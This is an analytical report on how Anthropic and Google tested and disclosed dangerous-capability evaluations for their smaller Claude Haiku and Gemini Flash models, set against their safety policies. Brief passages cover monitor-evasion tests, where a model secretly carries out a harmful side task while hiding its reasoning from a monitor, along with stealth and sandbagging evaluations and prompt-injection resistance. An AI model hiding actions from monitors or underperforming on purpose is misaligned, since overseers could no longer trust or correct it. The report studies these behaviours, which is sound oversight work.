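Anthropic made two minor revisions to its policy in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. In May, it narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Anthropic mentions no change to the conditions for a comprehensive assessment in its summaries of these revisions.

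Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals for improving safety, and Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of all the company's publicly deployed models together. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, whereas Anthropic does commit to a Risk Report every three to six months.

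Anthropic kept that schedule in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. For an upgrade like the one in October 2024, its obligations under this version depend on how much more capable the new model is:

- If Anthropic determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model when it deploys it.
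- If the model falls short of that, Anthropic need not publish a separate risk analysis at release. The next Risk Report must cover the model if it is still deployed, including its capability evaluations and their results, although Anthropic may analyse similar models together.

This removes one source of the confusion in October 2024. Anthropic now compares new models with models whose risks it has analysed publicly, so it can no longer use an undisclosed round of tests as the baseline. An upgrade also cannot go unreported indefinitely just because it falls slightly below a threshold.

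The new rule is also looser because Anthropic no longer defines a significant change as a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, and decides for itself whether a model qualifies. Had these rules applied in October 2024, Anthropic could have argued either way about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than its predecessor in every risk domain but which Anthropic did not consider close to needing new safeguards. The public might have had an analysis at release or waited up to six months for one.

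Anthropic has published more about its recent mid-range models than these rules require. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has separate sections for individual tests of automated AI research and hacking, such as training a language model and attacking a network. In the card for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, an increase that test results from a larger model would not have revealed.

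## Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024: a small model that outscored older large ones

Anthropic covered Claude 3.5 Haiku and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single addendum. It said it had tested both models for dangerous capabilities but reported results only for Sonnet. The omission may matter because Haiku, though the smallest model in the range, was better at fixing software than Claude 3 Opus and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models whose assessments Anthropic had already described publicly. Anthropic also used software engineering skill as an early sign of dangerous autonomy.

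### What Anthropic reported about Haiku

Anthropic wrote twice in the addendum that "both models underwent extensive safety evaluations", including comprehensive testing for biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. But it named only the upgraded Sonnet when it described the frontier-risk tests, gave the results and judged that ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary. In the launch post, Anthropic likewise said that it had evaluated the upgraded Sonnet for catastrophic risks and that ASL-2 remained appropriate "for this model". Neither document assigns Haiku a safety level.

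The statement that "these models" did not trigger the full evaluation protocol covers Haiku too, and it raises the same unanswered question about the six-month limit as it does for Sonnet. The US and UK institutes tested only Sonnet, and Anthropic mentioned an assessment by METR without naming the model, so it is unclear whether any outside group tested Haiku.

Anthropic probably ran at least some of its tests on Haiku, because it had automated tests ready and named the three domains. But the sentence may be loose wording in a document about two models. It appears in the section on frontier risks, shortly after a paragraph that describes the tests as tests of Sonnet. Anthropic gave no scores, thresholds or conclusion for Haiku.

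Anthropic disclosed more about Haiku's everyday behaviour. It tested both models in fourteen policy areas and six languages, and found Haiku less likely to give harmful answers than Claude 3 Haiku, especially outside English. On one set of toxic requests, Haiku correctly refused 88.0%, the lowest rate of the six Claude models compared. It also wrongly refused 4.8% of the harmless requests from the same source, again the lowest rate of the six.

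A year later, in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic published less favorable results for the 2024 model, by then called Claude Haiku 3.5. In long simulated conversations, the older model failed up to 25% of the time in certain risk areas. In conversations about biological and other deadly weapons, it was more likely than Haiku 4.5 to keep trusting a user's claimed profession after the user's questions no longer fit it. These results concern safeguards, but they make the missing capability results more important, because users who can persuade a model to answer harmful questions get more access to what it knows.

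### Could a larger model's results cover Haiku?

A larger model's results could cover Haiku only if that model was at least as good at the skills that matter for each danger. Anthropic published enough ordinary benchmark scores to compare Haiku with three possible stand-ins:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
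| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 40.6% | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 74% | 38% | 64% | 78% |
| Simulated retail customer service | 51.0% | 45.1% | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| Simulated airline customer service | 22.8% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| HumanEval (short coding problems) | 88.1% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 69.2% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
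| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.6% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 65.0% | 67.9% | 75.1% | 78.0% |

Claude 3 Opus is a reasonable stand-in for Haiku on science knowledge. It scored almost nine percentage points higher on GPQA and had gone through the full protocol, including a trial with human participants. If Opus gave non-experts only minor help with biology, a model with less scientific knowledge should not give them much more.

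Opus's autonomy results cannot stand in for tests of Haiku, because Haiku solved nearly twice as many problems as Opus on both SWE-bench and the internal coding test. Haiku also beat the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both, so the June tests of that model do not cover it either. Anthropic published no hacking results for Haiku. Programming is the closest skill Anthropic did measure, and Haiku's higher scores there suggest that the older models are poor stand-ins for cybersecurity too.

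The upgraded Sonnet is the only good model to compare Haiku with in every domain. It scored higher than Haiku on every benchmark that Anthropic reported for both, and Anthropic had just judged that Sonnet did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not include this comparison, though a single sentence would have given readers a sound reason to expect that Haiku was also below the thresholds.

Haiku's ranking depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained problems, it trailed the original Sonnet by about four points. On exam-style tests it was roughly level with GPT-4o mini, scoring 41.6% against 40.2% on GPQA and 69.2% against 70.2% on MATH. It outscored the older Claude models on tests that required exploring a large body of code, editing it and correcting its own mistakes. That improvement was the most relevant to autonomy, and a developer that ranked its models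 by exam scores alone would have missed it.

None of these benchmarks is a dangerous-capability evaluation, so even the comparison with the upgraded Sonnet doesn't settle how dangerous Haiku's capabilities were. Answering graduate-level science questions and repairing software are different skills from troubleshooting work with a virus and breaking into software. A generally stronger model can also be worse at a particular dangerous task, as Opus was when it scored below Claude 2.1 on some questions about biological design. Haiku's training data ran to July 2024, three months later than Sonnet's, which suggests that Haiku was not simply a smaller copy of Sonnet with the same strengths and weaknesses.

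How much this matters depends on how far the upgraded Sonnet was below each threshold. Sonnet failed most of Anthropic's medium hacking challenges, so to reach that threshold Haiku would have needed to be far better at hacking despite being worse at programming, which is very unlikely. The margin was smaller in virology, where Sonnet had already surpassed the human baseline on one test. Haiku's much lower science scores make it unlikely that it did better there, but a direct test would have taken little effort and settled the question.

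### Text first, images later

Anthropic announced Haiku on 22 October as a text-only model, "with image input to follow", so the addendum has no image benchmarks for it. Because computer use in Anthropic's system relies on screenshots, the questions about computer use that the company examined for Sonnet did not apply to a text-only Haiku.

Image input can change how a model could help an attacker. For example, a user could photograph a failed experiment instead of describing it, and some biology tests use figures to measure this kind of skill. A developer that adds image input to a released model should therefore test and document the change in capability, even if the model's name stays the same.

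In November 2025, Anthropic's addendum still described a text-only launch and gave no image results for Haiku. Anthropic added a note about Haiku's price to the launch post in December 2024 but did not change the statement on catastrophic risk, which covered only Sonnet. It also did not add risk results to the addendum in the two weeks between Haiku's announcement and general availability.

### Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025

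Anthropic documented the next Haiku far better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released on 15 October 2025, had its own 39-page system card, including about four pages on evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, although the two models before it, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were under ASL-3.

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku outscored older, larger models, Anthropic could not rely on those models' results, as they had stricter safeguards. It had to show that the small model was less dangerous than they were. Anthropic used "rule-out" evaluations, meant to confirm that a model is clearly below the ASL-3 thresholds, and said it chose this approach because the model belonged to a smaller class. It tested several versions of the model, including some without the usual safety training, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most of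 the tests. The released version's results were not significantly different.

Anthropic also explained what it had left out. It used only automated tests, with no human uplift trials and no sessions in which experts probed the model. It gave low priority to tests on which models already scored near the maximum. It did not arrange testing by government partners before release because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. Anthropic introduced the section as covering all CBRN risks but reported results only for biology.

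For comparison, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model that it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025:

| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Questions about biological figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hardest SWE-bench Verified problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
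| Cybench hacking challenges, solved at least once in 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Both models scored well below the 50% threshold for autonomy. The policy had no threshold for cybersecurity, but Haiku 4.5 was clearly weaker than Sonnet 4 in that area.

The biology results are more mixed. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of the five evaluations that Anthropic used to rule out ASL-3. It scored higher than Sonnet 4 on the first long virology task, mainly because it was better at designing sequences, and slightly higher on parts of a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Anthropic argued that the model was not "robustly capable" of sequence design, because it did very badly at it in the second virology task, and that its scores on the first task were still well below those of the ASL-3 models. Anthropic judged that the results together were enough to rule out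 a need for ASL-3.

That conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic overstated it when it wrote that the model was "well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains". Readers had to look up the biology thresholds in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the limits of 50% and 80% that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet still applied to the first long virology task, Haiku's 76% was near the top of the uncertain range between them. A trial with human participants is a natural way to resolve such a result, but Anthropic had decided not to run one.

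An independent measure also puts Haiku 4.5 close to Sonnet 4 in general ability. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a page in the research group's database of models, gives Haiku 4.5 a score of 143 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both released on 22 May 2025, scored 142 and 143. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 but placed Haiku 4.5 at a lower safety level, so the index does not separate models by safety level, and only specific tests could justify the lower level for Haiku.

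Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, said the ASL-2 decision was based on the model's limited CBRN risk and referred readers to the system card for the full reasoning. Anthropic had offered no such explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026

The next Haiku came almost a year later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), dated 7 October, presents it as a model for cheap, high-volume work that costs on average about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. According to Willison (2026), its price for shorter requests matches that of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna.

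This time Anthropic did not try to rule out the lower danger threshold, CB-1. In its Transparency Hub summary of the Haiku 5.5 system card, Anthropic (2026) says that it treats the model as meeting this threshold. A model meets CB-1 if it could give real help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to make an existing type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore released Haiku 5.5 with automated filters against such help, the same protection it used for the larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

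As with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on Haiku 5.5, because the model was "not at the frontier". Less testing is easier to defend when the developer assumes the model is dangerous and protects it accordingly. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or outscored Sonnet 5 but scored below Opus 5.

For CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic openly based its conclusion on larger models. It estimated that Haiku 5.5 was much less capable in this area than Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. None of those models met CB-2, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku did not either. It used the same reasoning for automated AI research, where Haiku was much less capable than Opus 5.5.

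Anthropic also disclosed an exception, in which Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. This does not undermine the conclusion, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on longer research tasks. But it shows that a small model can outperform much stronger ones at a skill relevant to dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic found it only because it tested the small model directly.

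Anthropic did not apply this reasoning to alignment risk, the danger that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, because a less capable model can still pose that risk. It assessed Haiku 5.5 separately and rated the risk as low. In one test, a model had to secretly carry out a harmful side task with its reasoning hidden from a monitor. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

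Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges with its cyber safeguards switched off. Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. However, Haiku 5.5 outperformed the older, larger Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stricter cyber safeguards than Haiku 4.5 had, but allowed it to help with more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5 was.

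## Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: released first, documented in April 2025

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024 and made the model generally available on 5 February 2025. It published a model card on 15 April, 125 days after the experimental release and 69 days after general availability. Google said in the card that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations but did not give the results.

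### What Google said at launch

Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster and cheaper models, and Pro for its larger ones. But Pichai, in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, called the new generation "our most capable model yet", and 2.0 Flash was its only model on release day. Developers could use it through Google's programming interface, and Gemini users worldwide could select a version adapted for chat. Google restricted speech and image generation to early partners and expected general availability in January.

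In the safety section of its launch post, Google mentioned "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations" and a review by its internal Responsibility and Safety Committee. It had also used Gemini 2.0 to automate part of its red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework or report any test results.

Google took its most specific precautions with prototypes built on the model. One prototype, Project Mariner, operates a web browser and scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. Google limited Mariner to the active browser tab, made it ask for confirmation before purchases, and was training it to resist prompt injection. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its reasoning on whether a similar ability changed the most severe risks. Google published nothing comparable, though only trusted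 testers could use Mariner.

### What the card disclosed

Google DeepMind's six-page *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the tests the company ran before release. This establishes that Google tested the model, which OpenAI had left unclear for GPT-4o mini. But Google did not name the domains, describe the tests, give a score or threshold, or state whether the model had come near a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

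It is also unclear when the tests took place. The benchmark table describes the generally available version, so "prior to release" could mean before December or before February. The card links to version 2.0 of the framework. Google DeepMind's list of versions dates it to 4 February 2025, one day before general availability and almost eight weeks after the experimental release. Google may have linked to the version that was current when it wrote the card. If the tests came before the December release, the only published framework they could have followed was version 1.0, which Google had promised to fully implement only by early 2025.

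Google did publish results for content safety, which concerns how often a model breaks rules on ordinary harmful content. It gave only the change from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −1.0% | Fewer violations |
| Safety in several languages | −1.0% | Fewer violations |
| Safety of text responses to images | +1.5% | More violations |
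| Tone of refusals | +1.5% | Better tone |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | None | No change |

Google described the violation rates for images as low overall but did not publish them, so readers could not tell whether 1.5% was a large change. These tests measure safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities.

Google deferred fuller reporting to other documents, promising one technical report for each model family and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences", without specifying the interval. A day later, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) stated that the next technical report would follow the general availability of the 2.5 series and that a dangerous-capability report was "coming soon". The card described Gemini 2.5 Pro as part of the 2.0 series, so one report could cover both generations. In that case, owners of applications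 already running on 2.0 Flash would have to wait for a report centred on a different model.

Google had reported more for the previous generation. Its technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes dangerous-capability evaluations of Gemini 1.5 Pro in areas such as offensive cybersecurity, self-proliferation and persuasion.

### A Flash model that outscored the previous Pro

Gemini 2.0 Flash outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in Google's model card, though its name suggests a minor model. The table shows nine of the 13 benchmarks.

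| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.0% | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 77.9% | 86.5% | 90.9% |
| HiddenMath (unpublished competition problems) | 47.2% | 52.0% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming in Python) | 30.7% | 34.2% | 34.5% |
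| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 8.6% | 24.9% | 29.9% |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 62.3% | 65.9% | 71.7% |
| MRCR (understanding very long texts) | 71.9% | 82.6% | 70.5% |
| EgoSchema (video analysis) | 66.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

Google recommended 2.0 Flash as an upgrade for 1.5 Pro customers who wanted "slightly better quality" and faster responses. The earlier evaluations of 1.5 Pro therefore covered a mostly weaker model, and Google had not documented a larger 2.0 model whose evaluations could be used in place of Flash's.

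But most of the gains were modest. One percentage point on GPQA and 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench do not suggest a large increase in dangerous knowledge or hacking skill. If 1.5 Pro was far below every CCL, 2.0 Flash probably was too. Google could have made this argument in December by publishing the comparison and a short account of how far 1.5 Pro had been from each level.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, a warning level set below the CCL, but not the CCL. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, was probably no more dangerous. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, more than three months after 2.0 Flash first became available.

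The scores also affect which voluntary commitments applied. Gemini 2.0 Flash probably fell within the scope of the White House text if the frontier there is fixed at July 2023, but less clearly if the frontier moves as newer models are released. It may also have met the Seoul definition, because it was close to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tests. It scored 77.6% on MMLU-Pro, against Sonnet's 78.0%, and was ahead on MATH, but trailed by about five points on GPQA. The comparison is rough because Google and Anthropic ran these tests separately, but it shows that the name "Flash" alone is not enough to tell whether the commitments applied.

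### The experimental label and the dispute over late cards

Google explained the missing documentation only when reporters asked about a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch in early April 2025 that Google had not published a model card for 2.5 Pro because it considered the release experimental. Doshi said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before general availability.

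This makes some sense, because a developer may change an experimental model every few weeks and a card for an early version could soon be out of date. But people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the developer calls the release. Google offered 2.0 Flash to every Gemini user on the first day, so the release was not limited. It could have published a short, dated card and revised it later.

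For 2.0 Flash, the argument also applies to less than half the delay. The model was experimental for 56 days, then went another 69 days as a finished product without a model card.

Most of the criticism in 2025 concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, called the model's launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. This criticism would be too harsh for the 2.0 launch post, in which Google discussed safety at some length, though vaguely.

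Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro with three sets of pledges: the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and the Seoul commitments. They thought the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". It first sent that statement on 2 April and had still not published a card a week later. Google also did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

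Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet their own basic transparency commitments were releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to impose requirements the companies could not avoid.

Google published the card for 2.0 Flash on 15 April and the one for 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about two weeks after its first statement to Nolan and Kahn. The timing suggests that the criticism sped up both, although Google may already have been preparing them. Fortune then reported that Google had replied, calling any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Bankston called the six-page card for 2.5 Pro "meager".

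Google's denial is defensible if the complaint is only about lateness, because none of the passages Nolan and Kahn quoted sets a deadline. It is weaker on content, because the White House text calls for reports that cover dangerous-capability evaluations. Google barely covered them for 2.0 Flash, listing them in a single line without even a general conclusion.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments.

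### When a model needs its own assessment under versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google's first framework had aimed at new tests after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both figures are absent from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September 2025. Google replaced them with a distinction between new models and new versions of a model:

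- For a new frontier model, Google assesses the risks for the first external deployment.
- For a later version, it conducts a further assessment if the version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Google runs general capability tests, for example after a round of training, to decide whether a later version qualifies. This rule is firmer than the one in the first framework because Google now describes what it does rather than what it aims to do. It is also harder to check, since Google sets no numerical threshold for "material". Google did not define a frontier model in this version either, so an outsider could not tell whether a strong Flash model was one.

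Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, added a definition of a frontier model as one whose general abilities in reasoning and agentic work "near or exceed those of other Google models". Versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Neither criterion depends on a model's size, price or name.

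If these definitions had applied in December 2024, 2.0 Flash would almost certainly have counted as a new frontier model, because it belonged to a new generation and outscored the previous Pro model. Google would have had to carry out a full "critical capability assessment" before the experimental release. The only exception is for low-risk deployments, which Google defines as small, private releases to particular groups. The experimental release would not have qualified, because it was open to all Gemini users.

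In 3.1, Google narrowed the condition for later versions. A version now needs a further assessment only if it has materially improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The second condition saves effort when a model gets much better at something harmless, such as translation, but it requires Google to judge the danger before running the full tests for it. Google may use lighter versions of its dangerous-capability evaluations to inform that judgement, but it does not commit to doing so.

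Google compares a new version with the last fully assessed one, as Anthropic did in its October 2024 policy, so small upgrades should not add up unnoticed. Google may also apply the same comparison to non-frontier models.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions. The review also criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability, and suggests that it publish regular risk reports as Anthropic does. The criticism is especially relevant to Flash models, because Google decides internally not to run a full assessment of them.

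Neither version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to publish results for each model. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with governments. For other models, Google decides whether to publish, so it could still leave a release undocumented for months, as it did in December 2024, without breaching the framework.

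### Gemini 3 Flash: relying openly on a larger model

Google later began to explain itself much better. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025), Google wrote that it had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model reached no CCL. Because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, Google concluded that it was unlikely to reach one either, and wrote that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro".

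Readers can learn from this paragraph, but not from the 2.0 Flash card, which model Google tested, why it considers the results relevant and what it concluded. They can also check the evidence, because Google had published the Gemini 3 Pro report a month earlier.

That report covers five areas. The results were not equally far from the thresholds:

| Area | Main finding for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold |
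|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate answers, but too little detail or novelty to help attackers significantly | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one from start to finish | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | No significant increase over earlier models | Not reached |
| Machine-learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but substantially below the alert threshold | Not reached |
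| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None given |

Relying on Pro's results is convincing for machine-learning research, where the margin was large. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, where Pro had already reached the alert threshold, leaving less margin if Flash were unexpectedly good at hacking. Google's general statement that Flash was "less capable" does not rule that out. The company reported no separate cyber test of Gemini 3 Flash, though it reported such tests for later Flash models.

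Google DeepMind disclosed another substitution in the Pro report. It ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, found no material change in the final version, and ran limited extra tests as a precaution. The conclusion about Flash therefore rested partly on results from an unreleased version of another model. Both substitutions are reasonable, and readers could evaluate them because Google described them.

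### The Flash cards of 2026

Google released Flash models quickly in 2026 and documented most of them briefly. The model cards differ mainly in how Google justified its conclusion about dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Card | Model whose results Google used | Google's reason | Dangerous-capability tests reported for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Less capable | None |
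| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the framework's domains | Extra cyber tests, without scores |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the framework's domains | Extra cyber tests, without scores |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | Full assessment of its own | All the framework's domains |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No material increase in the framework's domains | Unspecified "assessments" |

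Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) presents a cheap model for work such as translation and classification, and relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, the company's most capable system at the time.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) no longer argued that Flash was less capable than Pro. It said the model "excels at agents and coding" but reported no material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas relevant to frontier safety. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, Google tested 3.5 Flash separately in that domain and found it below the CCL.

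Google used almost the same wording again in July, calling Gemini 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model". The claim was harder to defend this time because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the smaller model beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark listed. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%.

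The second result matters because machine-learning research is one of the framework's domains, and a gain of 21 points on a related benchmark looks like a material increase in performance. Google could reply that MLE-Bench measures individual engineering tasks, whereas the CCLs concern substantially accelerating AI progress or automating whole research teams. That would support the conclusion that 3.6 Flash was below the CCLs, but not the claim that the model had made no material advance. Google reported extra tests only for cybersecurity.

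Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, a model that matches or exceeds Google's other models is a frontier model, and a new frontier model needs its own assessment. Google seems to have treated 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash as later versions of a model it had already assessed. In the model cards, Google traces 3.6 Flash back through 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro, but does not explain whether "based on" means that the models share a foundational training run. If they do not, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash should each have had a full assessment.

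Google did carry one out for the next model. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) includes a table of findings for every domain and links to a separate report. The model reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN but no CCL. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of two CBRN scenarios. Google still placed the model below the CBRN CCL because average results were modest and experts had to steer it to get certain details.

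Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold, so a Flash model had produced a more worrying CBRN result than the earlier Pro. The increase may have come with 3.7 Flash, or better testing may have revealed it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released a month earlier, may also have already passed the threshold. Google had reported no CBRN tests of that model, although it had strengthened its CBRN safeguards.

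Google's CBRN findings are somewhat hard to reconcile. Version 3.1 had introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and mark significant but less than severe risks. Google concluded that 3.7 Flash was close enough to the CCL to set off the alert, yet it ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the lower Tracked Capability Level. Both can be true if the two levels are close together. The GovAI team member had already complained in their review that Google did not explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm.

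Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after 3.7 Flash. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported that Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to ship in June. The small Gemini 3.8 Flash was by then Google's best model on an index that combines many benchmarks, so Google had no stronger released model whose results could cover it.

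Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on a comparison with the previous Flash model, 3.7 Flash. It reports that Google's assessments found no meaningful new capabilities or material increase in the framework's domains. This is better evidence than 3.1 Pro was for 3.6 Flash, because the comparison is recent and the full assessment behind it was only weeks old.

Cybersecurity is again the weak point. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the cyber alert threshold, and 3.8 Flash was better at programming. According to Shao, it passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, while Google had reported 65.3% for 3.7 Flash. Google also offered a cybersecurity version to governments and other approved organisations. It had mentioned extra cyber tests for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash in similar circumstances but did not specify any for 3.8 Flash, though such tests may be among the "assessments" it mentioned.

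The short format also takes some effort to follow. A reader looking for information about 3.8 Flash's training data has to go from its card back through those for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. This lets Google avoid repeating unchanged facts, but each card is useful only as long as the earlier ones stay online and still describe the new model accurately.

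Google continued to write much longer reports for some models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) had separate sections on elicitation, independent testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform in CBRN evaluations.

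## Comparing the five releases and testing the reasons for doing less

None of the three developers published a dangerous-capability score for any of the five models at launch. The releases differed in whether the developer said it had tested the model, how long readers waited for more information, and what reason the developer gave for doing less.

| Release | Did the developer say it tested this model? | Scores published | Delay | Reason for doing less |
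|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, in three domains | None, only a statement that it was below the thresholds | None | Below the 4x effective-compute trigger |
| GPT-4o mini | No | None | GPT-4o's results came 21 days later, with none for GPT-4o mini | Same safeguards as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had assessed |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, in three domains | None at launch, a few in February 2025 as a comparison | None for the conclusion, four months for the scores | Did not trigger the full evaluation protocol; Anthropic named no condition |
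| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in general terms | None | No results followed | The same statement |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, but only in April 2025 | None | 125 days | None at launch; Google later defended a similar gap by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental |

In four of the five cases, the developer said it had run tests but did not publish the results. The reasons in the last column are mostly reasons for testing less, and they do little to explain why a company would not publish results it already had.

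### The model was below the trigger

Only Anthropic gave this reason, which amounts to claiming that the most recent tests still apply because the new model has not advanced far enough beyond the one tested.

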